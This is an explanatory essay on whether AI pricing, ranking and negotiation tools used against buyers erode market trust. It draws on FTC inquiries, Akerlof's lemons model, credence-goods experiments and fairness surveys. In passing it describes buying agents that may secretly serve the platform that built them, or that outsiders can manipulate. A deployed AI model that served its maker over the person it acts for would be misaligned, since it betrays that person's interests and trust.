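# Does AI Optimization Against Users Erode Trust in Markets?

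## What it would mean for AI to erode trust in markets

Trade between strangers depends on trust, which is the willingness to rely on a trading partner who could exploit you, because you expect that they won't. Sellers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, choose which products a shopper sees first, test how much people will pay, persuade, and negotiate. Some of these uses help buyers, but others earn the seller more money at the buyer's expense. Regulators, consumer groups and business scholars disagree about whether widespread use of AI against buyers' interests would make people trust markets less and trade less.

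Consider a hypothetical case, lightly adapted from a January 2025 study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection. A parent with a newborn orders infant formula through a shop's app, picks fast delivery, and then searches for a thermometer. The shop's software has already labeled this customer a "new parent", and it treats the choice of fast delivery as a sign that the customer is too rushed to compare prices. It therefore fills the first page of results with more expensive thermometers and puts the cheaper ones a few screens down. The study used the example to illustrate what pricing and ranking tools could do (FTC 2025).

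Some invented numbers help. Suppose a $20 thermometer and a $35 thermometer do the same job, each costs the shop $12, and the parent would pay up to $45. If the parent buys the cheap one, the parent gains $25 and the shop gains $8. If the parent buys the dear one, the parent gains $10 and the shop gains $23. The total is $33 either way, and the software has moved $15 of it across the counter. That is optimization against users: using data or AI to raise the seller's gain by lowering the gain of the person the seller deals with. (No price changed in this story. Every customer could have bought either thermometer for the same money, so the term has to cover rankings, sales talk and negotiation as well as prices.)

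The same shop could use AI to forecast how many thermometers to stock, which cuts waste, or to find the thermometer that suits a baby who won't sit still. Either use would increase the $33 itself. Robert Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2026, distinguishes "AI shifting value" from "AI creating value" (Hedges 2026, in *Your Data, Their Profit*).

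Real systems often work for some users and against others. In *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), Daniel Gilman of the International Center for Law & Economics, who is sceptical of regulating these practices, cites work by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues on a European ride platform. He reports that 62.5% of riders did better when the platform tailored prices to them than under a uniform price, and that average prices fell slightly. But the riders least sensitive to price lost enough that riders as a group ended up slightly worse off.

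Ordinary bargaining also moves money from one side to the other, but people don't see it as a betrayal because both sides know they are haggling and either can bluff. Haggling is older than uniform price tags, which purportedly began with American Quakers in the mid-to-late 1800s (Spivack, 2026, *The Price is Right*). FTC staff imagined a car dealership where a visitor browses models on an in-store kiosk, and the software marks the visitor as a first-time buyer who may not know the options and promotes particular financing to them. The dealer has begun negotiating while the visitor thinks they are just looking at cars.

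### Prices, information and agents

Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time with demand, supply or cost, while every buyer at a given moment faces the same price. Airline fares that rise as the flight fills are a familiar example. Surge pricing is dynamic pricing that raises prices when demand is high, as when a ride-hailing app charges more in the rain. Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means setting different prices for different people based on data about them. Dhar and Iwata (2026) describe this as pricing the rider rather than the ride. One example in the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) is a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because data show several children in the household.

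People, including lawmakers, confuse these terms. Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* that Maryland's 2026 ban on surveillance pricing calls the practice dynamic pricing. They also describe a case that looks like dynamic pricing but isn't. Reporters in Minnesota found that prices in the retailer Target's app jumped when a customer entered the store. The prices changed over time, but because of that individual customer's location.

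Information asymmetry means that one side of a trade knows something relevant that the other doesn't, as when the owner of a used car knows that the gearbox slips. In a shop with price tags, the buyer also has private information, since only the parent knows they would pay up to $45. As the shop gathers personal data, it can estimate that limit more closely, but the parent still can't see what the shop has inferred or what the next customer paid.

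An AI agent is an AI system that searches, negotiates, sets prices or buys on someone's behalf, such as an assistant that finds and books a flight. A buying agent acts for the buyer and a selling agent for the seller, though a shopper may struggle to tell which one they have. Dhar and Iwata imagine a household agent that knows you are low on medication, that you shop when stressed and that you rarely compare prices. An agent could use this knowledge to save you money or to exploit you. Hedges thinks an agent supplied by a shopping platform probably works for the company that built it.

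### How the systems work

A seller gathers data on a shopper, such as past purchases, location, type of phone, time of day, how many product pages they opened, and whether they arrived from a coupon site or from a search for one exact model. The seller can also buy data from brokers. Software uses this data to estimate willingness to pay, the most this person would pay for this product now. Geoghegan and colleagues stress that this differs from what the person can afford, because need and desperation raise willingness to pay. The software then sets a price, or keeps the price fixed and varies the discount or the ranking. The seller tests the result and feeds it back into the software.

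Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product costs the shop $2. Of 100 hurried shoppers, 80 would buy at $3 and 50 at $4, so the shop earns $80 from them at the lower price and $100 at the higher. Of 100 careful shoppers, 70 would buy at $3 and only 10 at $4, so it earns $70 or $20 from them. A shop that must pick one price picks $3 and earns $150. A shop that can tell the groups apart charges hurried shoppers $4 and careful shoppers $3. It earns $170 but makes 30 fewer sales. But if 70 hurried shoppers, rather than 50, would pay $4, the best single price is $4, and telling the groups apart lowers the price for careful shoppers by $1.

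Sellers find such numbers by experiment. In an A/B test, they split shoppers evenly between two prices for a fixed period. In a multi-armed bandit test, an algorithm shifts shoppers toward whichever price is earning more as the test runs. Sellers usually judge the results by sales or revenue during the test, so a customer who pays $4, hears about the $3 price a month later and never comes back counts as a success. Without tracking later purchases, the seller has no measure of the lost trust.

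### What the FTC staff found

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight firms that sell pricing tools and advice to hand over information under Section 6(b). The January 2025 staff study drew on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics. Together they worked with at least 250 clients, from grocers and clothing shops to online casinos. Staff described tools that recommend prices, tools that sort consumers into segments, and tools that rank products in search results. These tools could use data as detailed as a visitor's mouse movements or how much of a video they watched. Several vendors claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed margin gains of 1–4%.

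FTC staff did not establish how often any of those 250 clients charged two people different prices for the same thing. Some of the tools use pooled sales data to set prices for whole groups of stores, and some vendors disputed that their products individualize prices at all. The revenue figures come from the vendors, and margins can also grow because costs fall. Every worked example is hypothetical because, the FTC explained, it could release the firms' information only in aggregated or anonymized form. Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who voted against publication, objected to "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" (Ferguson (2025), *Dissenting Statement*). He was right on that narrow point. Geoghegan and colleagues cite the 250 clients as a sign that surveillance pricing is common, but the client count is evidence only that the tools sell.

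Better evidence has been slow to arrive. New FTC leadership cancelled the planned public comment period in 2025, according to Spivack, and in May 2026 consumer groups including the National Consumers League (2026) were still asking the agency to publish its full results. That August the FTC wrote that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood". In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-hailing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a new inquiry. Hedges estimates that personalized pricing would cost the average US household about $1,800 a year if it were widespread, but he gets that figure by assuming a typical price effect of 3% to 12% and applying it across spending categories.

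### Trust, participation and the chain between them

Suppose a garage replaces a part that was fine, and the customer finds out. A customer who distrusts only that garage will go to another one, but distrust of garages in general does far more harm to honest mechanics. A customer who distrusts all garages may still pay for repairs because the car has to run. Market participation (whether, how often and how much people trade in a market) can therefore hold steady while trust collapses. It can also fall without any loss of trust. The 30 hurried shoppers who refused to pay $4, for example, bought nothing, but they need not have distrusted anyone.

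A buyer who distrusts a seller can respond in several ways. They can leave the market, by going without or repairing what they already own, or switch to another seller. They can search more, using extra browser tabs and a second phone. They can hide their data, for which Hedges suggests private browser windows, refusing cookies, a throwaway email address, and shopping in person without a loyalty card. He finds these steps tedious and thinks they help only a little. They can use a buying agent, but then they have to trust whoever built it. Or they can keep buying and resent it.

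Of these, only leaving directly reduces trade. Extra searching takes the buyer time but may never show up in sales figures, and resentful buying may show up only in surveys. So a poll can find many angry shoppers even when sales haven't fallen.

For AI to erode trust in markets in the full sense, a chain of things has to happen:

1. Sellers optimize against users.
2. Users notice.
3. They judge the treatment unfair.
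4. They come to distrust that seller.
5. They come to distrust the market, including sellers who behaved well.
6. They trade less.

People will drop out along a chain this long. If half the people at each step went on to the next, about 3 in 100 of those whom sellers had optimized against would end up trading less. People seem especially likely to drop out at the noticing step. Shoppers on the grocery-delivery service Instacart learned how its price tests worked only after investigators compared many people's prices for the same items. A parent who never scrolls down to the $20 thermometer pays $15 more without losing any trust.

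On the other hand, people can enter the chain partway along. Geoghegan and colleagues mention a JetBlue customer-service reply that went viral for suggesting that a customer unhappy with a fare clear their browser history. Readers of that exchange could start distrusting airline websites even if JetBlue had used nobody's data and they had never flown JetBlue. Because false rumours can also cause distrust, distrust could spread ahead of the practice as easily as lag behind it.

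### Two expectations

People who expect erosion tend to see trust as something sellers share. In July 2024, when he voted to launch the FTC's study, Ferguson warned that consumers might find personalized pricing unfair even where it is legal, and that it "may undermine their trust in the digital marketplace". Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that took part in the Instacart investigation, likewise argues that pricing by willingness to pay undermines transparency, predictability and fairness across the whole economy. On this view, the shop keeps all of its extra $15, but customers become suspicious of every shop with an app.

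Dhar and Iwata also hold that extraction erodes trust, but their evidence pulls in a slightly different direction. From interviews with more than 200 chief executives they conclude that companies do best over the long run when they grow trust along with the business. If so, a company that squeezes its customers pays for much of the damage itself, and it has a selfish reason to stop. (Chief executives are also likely to say this sort of thing in interviews.)

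Others expect the loss of trust to be contained. Gilman gives the example of a carton of milk. Because data are imperfect, a personalized price will usually be set for a broad group, and many neighbours will pay the same. The shopper sees the price before buying and knows of other shops nearby that sell the same milk, so competition limits what the seller can charge. Spivack adds that coupons for first-time visitors and discounts on abandoned carts have become routine, and that many customers now expect or welcome them. Buyers are also getting software of their own. Hedges, a critic of the industry, describes programs that pose as shoppers with different profiles to catch sellers varying their prices, and Dhar and Iwata concede that a loyal buying agent could filter out manipulative offers.

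Each of these checks works only under certain conditions. Competition disciplines a seller only if shoppers can compare offers, and one of the FTC's examples is a ride-hailing company that charges a user more because the user's phone has no rival apps. Shoppers who seem used to a practice may only be resigned to it, and their purchases would look the same either way. A buying agent protects the buyer only if its maker wants it to.

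The disagreement is mainly about whether buyers can tell sellers apart. If they can, they punish the shop that hid the cheap thermometers, and the market as a whole loses little. If they can't, they have to suspect every shop, so honest shops lose customers too, and some may leave the market or start hiding thermometers themselves. Economists call the extreme version market unraveling, and their standard account of it, the lemons model, starts from the used car with the slipping gearbox.

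## What economic theory predicts

### Cars that buyers cannot judge

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, set out to explain why a new car loses so much of its price the day it leaves the showroom. Owners learn how good a car is by driving it, but buyers can't tell, so good used cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell for the same price. Owners of lemons are glad to sell at that price, while owners of good cars would rather keep them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field when it awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics Nobel.

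In Akerlof's example, the quality q of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so both could gain from any sale. But an owner sells only if the price p is at least q. At any price up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, so they are worth an average of 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers who work this out won't buy at any price.

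If the units are thousands of dollars, every owner sells at a price of $2,000. The average car is then worth $1,000 to its owner, and buyers will pay $1,500 for it. At $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, and buyers will pay only $1,125 for one of the rest. At $1,125, more owners withdraw, and buyers will pay about $844. The price keeps falling by a quarter at each step toward zero. Society loses an average of $500 per car, because the average car is worth $500 more to a buyer than to its owner. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would all sell at a price between $1,000 and $1,500, so the loss occurs only when one side knows more than the other.

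The collapse depends heavily on the assumed values, though. If the worst car were worth $1,000 to its owner instead of nothing, cars would be worth between $1,000 and $2,000 to their owners. At a price of $2,000 every owner would sell, and the average car would be worth $2,250 to a buyer, so every car would change hands. Akerlof's market collapses because some of its cars are nearly worthless and buyers don't value cars enough more than owners do to make up for the bad ones.

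Much optimization against users looks like the milder case. The parent who paid $35 for a thermometer, when a $20 one would have been good enough, still gained $10 from the purchase. If every shop did this and every parent knew it, parents would be annoyed but would keep buying thermometers.

### How much exploitation buyers will put up with

Buyers leave a market only when its bad trades are worse for them than not trading. Suppose a buyer gains $20 from an honest trade and loses $40 from an exploitative one, such as buying a worthless warranty from a persuasive chatbot. If a share s of trades is exploitative and buyers can't tell which, their average gain is 20(1 − s) − 40s, or 20 − 60s dollars. They stay while s is under one third. Buyers with an alternative worth $5 leave once s reaches one quarter.

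So a market can lose all its buyers while most of its sellers are honest, and sales can hold steady until shortly before that happens. As the exploitative share rises from zero to 30%, the buyer's average gain falls from $20 to $2, but no buyer has a reason to leave. Real buyers differ in what they stand to gain, so they would leave more gradually. Steady sales are therefore weak evidence that exploitation is harmless.

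If buyers mistake half of the exploitative trades for good ones, they believe the exploitative share is s/2. They then expect to gain 20 − 30s dollars per trade and stay until s reaches two thirds, although their true average gain turns negative once s passes one third. When half of all trades are exploitative, buyers think they gain $5 per trade but actually lose $10. If they spot fewer than a third of the exploitative trades, they stay even when every trade is exploitative. Under these assumptions, a seller can keep customers as reliably by hiding exploitation better as by stopping it.

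Honest sellers can leave too, even after a fairly small scare. Suppose a market has 100 repair shops, 30 of them exploitative, each with 110 customers a month and $1,000 a month in fixed costs. An honest shop earns $10 per customer and an exploitative one earns $40. Then a news story keeps a fifth of all customers at home, so each shop sees 88. Honest shops now earn $880 and can't cover their costs. Twelve of them close and their customers spread out among the 88 remaining shops, which brings each shop back to 100 customers, enough for the honest ones to break even. But exploitative shops are now 30 of 88, or 34%, and once their share passes one-third, the average visit loses the customer money. More customers then stay home, and more honest shops close.

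The news story could have been false. Akerlof counts the loss of legitimate business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what dishonest sellers take from their own customers. In examples like this one, the lost business is the larger part.

### Repairs that buyers cannot check

Akerlof's used-car buyer eventually finds out about a bad gearbox, but the buyer of a credence good, a service that customers can't judge even afterwards, may never find out how good it was. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice to ask your mechanic to put the replaced part in your trunk. A mechanic who has to hand over the old part can't bill you for one they never changed. If you know how to inspect the part, you can also tell whether it needed replacing.

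The two economists distinguish three kinds of fraud. Undertreatment is doing a minor repair when the car needed a major one. Overtreatment is doing a major repair when a minor one would have fixed the car. Overcharging is billing for a major repair after doing a minor one. At first, overcharging only moves money from customer to garage, but customers who remember large bills may put off their next repair or check-up, which reduces trade.

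Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, chose the numbers that have become standard. A working car is worth 10 to the customer. Half the cars need a minor repair, which costs the garage 2, and half need a major repair, which costs 6 and would also fix a minor fault. The garage posts a whole-number price for each repair. The customer sees the prices and decides whether to go in without knowing which fault the car has. If the customer goes in, the garage diagnoses the car, repairs it and writes the bill. A customer who stays out gets 1.6, and so does a garage that serves nobody. Honest repairs cost 4 on average, so an honest deal leaves 6 to share, compared with 3.2 if the customer stays out.

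If no rules bind the garage, it earns most by always doing the minor repair and billing for the major one, and the customer expects this. The car will then work half the time, so the repair is worth 5 to the customer on average. A customer who can get 1.6 by staying out will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. At that price the garage earns 1, less than the 1.6 it gets for serving nobody, so no trade takes place.

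Under verifiability, the customer can see which repair the garage did but not which one the car needed. The garage can bill only for the work it did, so it does whichever repair has the larger markup. A customer who knows the garage's costs can therefore tell from its prices which repair it will favor. Prices of 6 and 10 both include a markup of 4, so the garage gains nothing by choosing the wrong repair, and economists assume that it will then be honest. The customer pays 8 on average and gains 2, and the garage gains 4.

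Under a rule of liability, the garage must leave the car working but can bill for whichever repair it chooses. It always bills for the major repair. Customers expect this, agree to any price up to 8, and drive away in a working car. Half of the bills are false, but customers pay no more than they expected.

Competition changes the prices. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) calculates what four competing garages would charge if a garage with no customers earns nothing.

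| Rule | One garage per customer | Four competing garages |
|---|---|---|
| None | No trade; each side keeps 1.6 | Price 3; customer gains 2, garage 1 |
| Verifiability | Prices 6 and 10; customer gains 2, garage 4 | Prices 3 and 7; customer gains 5, garage 1 |
| Liability | Price 8; customer gains 2, garage 4 | Price 5; customer gains 5, garage 1 |

Under verifiability, competition leads garages to charge 3 for a minor repair and 7 for a major one. A garage that always did the major repair would have to charge 7, leaving the customer 3. One that always did the minor repair would charge 3 and leave the customer 2 on average, since half the cars would still be broken. A garage that charges 3 and 7 has the same markup on both repairs, repairs honestly and leaves the customer 5 on average, so every customer chooses it.

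Without rules, competition brings customers back but does not make repairs honest. Dulleck and colleagues find this even when a garage earns 1.6 for staying idle, because one garage can now serve several customers and make 1 on each. In their solution, each of the four garages posts a price of 3 with a probability of 0.844, so the chance that none does is about 6 in 10,000, and nearly every customer goes in. Yet every car with a major fault comes out still broken, and the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gains from trade. A high number of transactions therefore does not show that customers trust their mechanics.

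Erlei and Meub say customers cannot punish bad garages by remembering them if everyone knows which round is the last and each customer knows only their own history. A garage has no reason to be honest in the last round, so customers expect fraud there whatever it does in the round before. It therefore has no reason to be honest in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dulleck and colleagues find an exception when garages compete, because a customer can then reward a good garage without giving anything up by going back to it. This makes possible an outcome in which some garages charge 5 for the first nine of 16 rounds and customers get the right repair often enough to keep coming.

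More generally, Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market deters fraud at no cost if customers are alike, if they are committed to the garage once it has diagnosed the problem, and if either verifiability or liability holds. Pricing from personal data is hard to reconcile with the first condition, since it is profitable only because customers differ. Real people also depart from these predictions. In the 2011 experiment, the market without rules did not collapse, liability helped a great deal, and verifiability barely helped.

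### Why buyers stay with sellers who exploit them

In the garage with no rules, customers know they are being cheated and go in because the price is low enough to make up for it. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) describes customers who don't know about hidden extra costs, such as ink that ends up costing ten times as much as the printer. It cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

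If every buyer reasoned carefully, hiding prices would backfire, because buyers would assume the worst about any hidden price. Sellers with decent prices would publish them, which would make the remaining hidden prices look even worse, until every seller disclosed. Gabaix and Laibson therefore suppose that some buyers don't think about add-ons at all.

In one example, a hotel room costs the hotel $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, since the extras cover the other $20. A rival called Transparent then advertises rooms at $100 with free extras and warns travelers about the first hotel's charges. The travelers go to the $80 hotel anyway and avoid the extras by bringing a phone and taking a taxi. If this costs them $10, they pay $90 in all, which is $10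 less than at Transparent. Transparent's warning has therefore helped travelers get a cheaper room from its competitor. Economists call this the curse of debiasing, and it explains why competition may fail to expose a trick that everyone in the industry knows about, even when advertising is free.

The trick keeps both kinds of guests only if at least half of them are unwary. Suppose 70 in 100 are. The hotel then breaks even at a room price of $86, because the 70 unwary guests pay an extra $20 each. Unwary guests pay $106 in total, while wary guests pay $86 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extra charge. Both kinds stay, and the unwary subsidize the wary. If fewer than half are unwary, the room price rises above $90, the total for wary guests exceeds $100 counting their trouble, and they switch to Transparent.

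Gabaix and Laibson note that hotels would like to turn wary guests away but usually can't tell who they are. Hotels could try to identify them with software that sorts shoppers by how carefully they compare prices. A hotel that succeeded would stop giving wary guests their discount, and they would lose their reason to tolerate hidden charges. Sorting could therefore weaken one of the things that keep hidden charges in place. Whether the unwary would end up better off depends on how hard hotels compete for them.

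Some economists doubt that exploiting customers is so profitable. Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff have argued that sellers who charge high prices for extras are partly short-sighted and would earn more from low prices and a good reputation. Dhar and Iwata reached a similar conclusion from their interviews with chief executives. The hotel example doesn't settle this, because its guests never come back.

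Buyers can also stay in a market, or join it, because personalized pricing benefits them. The shop in the earlier example would charge everyone $4 if it couldn't tell hurried shoppers from careful ones. Offering careful shoppers a $3 price raises its sales to them from 10 to 70, and hurried shoppers still pay $4. If the groups differ in ability to pay, the new buyers are mostly poorer people who couldn't afford the single price.

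Personalized pricing can favor the seller overall even when most consumers pay less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites an experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut consumers' total gain by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers paid less. Those consumers had no reason to leave, and some had a new reason to buy.

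Data about buyers can even revive a market of the kind Akerlof described. One of his other examples is medical insurance for Americans over 65, in which the buyer has the private knowledge. Older people know more about their health than an insurer does, so when the insurer raises its price the healthy drop out first and the people left are costlier to cover. An insurer with good data on each applicant could offer healthy ones a price worth taking. (It would also charge the sick more, or turn them down, and Akerlof used the example to argue for public insurance.)

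### Who pays for lost trust

When buyers can't tell sellers apart, they judge each one by the average. Akerlof points out that the reward for good quality then goes mostly to the whole group of sellers, because one good car raises the average only slightly. The damage from a bad car is also shared by the group.

In the earlier example, the market had 100 repair shops and 11,000 customers before the news story. If each additional exploitative shop leads 2% of customers to stay home, then when one honest shop turns exploitative, the market loses 220 customers, but that shop loses only about 2 of its 110. It now earns $40 from each of the remaining 108, or $4,320 a month instead of $1,100. The other 99 shops lose about 218 customers between them and get nothing in return. Each of them has the same incentive to turn exploitative.

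All shops in this market benefit from shared trust, and a shop that damages it bears only part of the loss. A platform with 40% of the customers would lose 88 of those 220, so it would have a better reason than a small shop to keep its own sellers honest. But a platform that large also has customers with few other places to go, which makes exploiting them safer. Akerlof had a similar worry. He expected that the private institutions that arise to protect trust would be large and could abuse their power.

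Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" lists several remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product to the seller. A brand name lets buyers retaliate by not buying that brand again. Akerlof suggests that chain restaurants cluster along highways because travelers don't know the local places and the chain's name tells them roughly what they will get. Licenses likewise tell customers roughly what to expect from doctors and barbers.

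Remedies such as guarantees and boycotts work only partly with AI sellers. A guarantee covers a thermometer that gives wrong readings, but not a results page that lists the cheap thermometer last. Customers can boycott a brand only if they know what it did.

Buyers can also protect themselves by checking what they buy. Akerlof describes shoppers in Indian bazaars who had to pick stones out of their rice because someone had deliberately mixed in stones that matched the grains. The shoppers trusted nobody but still bought rice, and their distrust led to hours of extra work. Distrust might have the same effect on people who check every price on two phones.

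### When software bargains for both sides

In the models so far, a person decides whether to buy. Xie considers a selling agent that sets the price and a buying agent that decides whether to accept it, each following a rule its owner fixed beforehand.

The selling agent estimates what the product is worth to this buyer. Call the estimate mS. Its owner has promised to leave the buyer a share η of that value, so the price is (1 − η) × mS. The buying agent makes its own estimate, mB, and its owner has told it to insist on a share σ, so it accepts any price up to (1 − σ) × mB. They trade only if

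mS / mB ≤ (1 − σ) / (1 − η).

Suppose both owners think it is fair for the buyer to keep 20% of the value. The right-hand side is then 1, and the agents trade only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. Say the selling agent estimates that a jacket is worth $120 to this buyer, and the buying agent estimates $100. The selling agent asks $96, the buying agent stops at $80, and the deal fails even though both follow the same rule, and even if the jacket cost only $50 to make. To close the gap, the seller would have to let the buyer keep a third of the $120 instead of a fifth.

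Xie separates three reasons why the deal could have failed, though a human shopper facing the $96 price might conclude that the seller was greedy. The owners may want different shares, the agents may disagree about the value, or the buyer may be unable to check that the seller followed its own rule. Proof can solve the last problem and sometimes helps when the agents disagree about the value, but it can't help when the owners want different shares.

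The seller can justify a high price by proving that its software produced the $120 estimate, since the buying agent may then raise its own estimate and pay more. Or the seller can prove that its software ran the promised rule on the declared data, which rules out a secret extra markup. Neither proof shows what the jacket is actually worth to the buyer, or that 20% is a fair share.

Xie expects sellers to offer too little of some kinds of proof and too much of others. When a seller proves that it followed a restrained rule, buyers avoid the work of checking and mistakenly reject fewer good offers. But the seller pays for the proof and gets only part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to offer it. Proof that mainly helps a seller defend a higher price is profitable for the seller and may leave buyers worse off.

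Proof could also loosen both sides' rules. In one of Xie's numerical cases, a seller without proof lets its agent charge whatever earns the most, and the buyer responds by demanding at least 25% of the value. With proof, the seller holds its agent to a price that all its buyers will accept, and the buyer lowers the demand to 5%. The seller's payoff, including the value of future dealings, rises from about 0.85 to 1.10 before it pays for the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that such a case exists, so they don't show how common it would be. Nobody has yet tested the model on data.

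A seller may hold back even without proof if it wants the buyer's future business. Suppose some buying agents will pay up to $80 and others up to $100, and the seller can't tell which is which. At $80 it sells to all of them, and at $100 only to the second group. If it cares only about today's sales, it should charge $100 whenever more than 80% of the agents will pay that much. In Xie's model, an offer above a buying agent's limit also damages the relationship, even if the agent turns it down, because the offer reveals what the seller was willing to try. The relationship here means things like how much the buyer's software checks this seller's offers and how readily it switches to another seller. With enough future trade at stake, $80 becomes the better price.

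Buyers can penalize a seller for past behavior only if their software recognizes the seller next time. If the seller can open a new storefront under a new name for $50, the penalty can't cost it more than $50.

### What the answer depends on

The models give no single answer on whether AI optimization against users would shrink trade, but they show which facts would decide it.

The risk that buyers abandon a market depends partly on how much they can lose in a bad trade. They have reason to leave when the worst deals make them poorer than if they had bought nothing, so the risk is greater in repairs, credit, insurance and investments than in thermometers and milk.

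The effect on trust also depends on whether buyers learn what is happening to them, and AI may help them do so. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) names used cars and insurance among the markets where buying agents could help most, since an agent can check many sources and find discrepancies that would take a person hours. (One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon.) If buying agents work as hoped, exploitative sellers will find it harder to hide, and the market will behave more like one where buyers spot every bad trade. Depending on how much exploitation there already is, that could push sellers to behave better or drive buyers out of the market. Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to respond by making their prices harder to compare.

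A buying agent can also fail its owner. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that such agents may favor certain marketplaces or that outsiders may manipulate their choices, and that prices would then stop reflecting what people want. They also describe how trade can fail without distrust. A bargainer who is in no hurry to agree has an advantage, and owners can give an AI agent almost any preferences. If both sides use stubborn agents, they miss deals that would have benefited both.

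Trust also depends on whether news of bad treatment reaches other buyers and identifies the right seller. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who check sellers before buying and leave feedback for later buyers. Making the checks easier helps buyers in the long run, but making them more thorough can hurt if later buyers see only that a seller failed and not why. For example, buyers may permanently avoid a good caterer who was already booked that day because they can't tell them from one who couldn't cook the menu. Poor feedback about bad treatment could similarly spread distrust to honest sellers.

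Nearly all of these models also assume that buyers care only about their own gain, so a parent who would be $10 better off buys the thermometer, even after learning that the software picked them out for the expensive one. If the parent dislikes being singled out more than they value the $10, they will refuse to buy. A market could therefore lose buyers at levels of exploitation that are safe in these models.

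## What people say about unfair and algorithmic prices

### Snow shovels and entitlements

A parent who refuses to buy a thermometer worth its price because software singled them out is objecting to how the shop treated them. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) studied such objections in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, using telephone surveys of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. Respondents heard short stories about shops, landlords and employers and said whether each had acted fairly. In the best-known story, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82% called this unfair or very unfair.

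The three researchers drew a principle from such answers, which they called dual entitlement. Buyers feel entitled to a reference price, usually the last price they paid or the going rate. They also think the seller is entitled to a reference profit, roughly its normal profit on the sale. A seller may raise prices to protect that profit, but not to increase it at the buyer's expense. The snowstorm raised demand for shovels without raising the store's costs, so the store gained $5 and the customer lost $5. If the wholesale price had gone up by $5, the store would only have kept its usual profit by charging $20.

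Under this principle, a firm can act fairly without being kind. Most people (79%) accepted a grocer passing on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce, and 75% accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs, even though the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move. When costs fell, 53% thought a table factory could fairly keep the whole saving.

Presentation also affects whether people consider a price fair. When a popular car was in short supply, 71% thought it unfair for a dealer to start charging $200 above list price, but 58% accepted a dealer who stopped offering a $200 discount. In both cases, the customer pays $200 more than before. People might be similarly lenient toward a shop that personalizes prices by handing out different coupons.

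In one story, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job very near the house and is unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 people, 91% called this unfair. Software that personalizes prices does roughly the same thing, though the landlord used only one fact about one tenant. The size of a markup seems to matter less. When a grocery chain charged 5% more in the one community where it had no competitors, 76% objected, and the answers hardly changed for markups of 10% or 15%.

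People also said they would act on these judgments. Sixty-eight percent said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearest one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. In a laboratory experiment, about three-quarters of students gave up $1 by choosing to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, rather than $12 with one who hadn't.

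But Kahneman and colleagues also thought resentment could fade. People use a reference price because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, so they may come to expect terms they resent at first. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, likewise treat market experience as a reference point for fairness. If they are right, personalized pricing might offend people mainly while it is new.

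### What Dutch shoppers would accept

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, surveyed representative samples of Dutch adults about new and old pricing practices. The first survey, of 1,233 people in April 2016, explained that web shops can adjust prices using data about a visitor, such as their country or the time of their visit, so two people may see different prices for the same product at the same moment. It avoided the term "price discrimination", which might have prompted objections. More than 80% still found the practice unacceptable and unfair to some extent. Asked on a seven-point scale whether it should be prohibited, 72% chose one of the top three points, and 41% chose the highest. Almost 80% thought the law should make web shops tell customers about it.

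Self-interest explains little of this opposition. About 65% of respondents still objected when the question described a discount based on someone's browsing, and it made little difference whether the discount went to them or to other people. However, 57% said they had never experienced such pricing, so many were judging it only from a description.

The second survey, in November 2016, gave 1,202 people 15 examples, some real and some invented. The researchers scored each example by taking the percentage who found it clearly acceptable (6 or 7 out of 7) and subtracting the percentage who found it clearly unacceptable (1 or 2). Nine of the examples show the range:

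| Practice | Score |
|---|---|
| Supermarket gives loyalty-card holders a discount | +32 |
| Students get a discount | +27 |
| Market vendor charges less to people who look poor | −22 |
| Holiday cottages cost more in school holidays | −25 |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains, with plenty in stock | −47 |
| Supermarket charges more in a street where rent is very high | −48 |
| Airline raises fares when a flight is almost full | −56 |
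| McDonald's charges more at an airport, though its costs are no higher | −58 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 |

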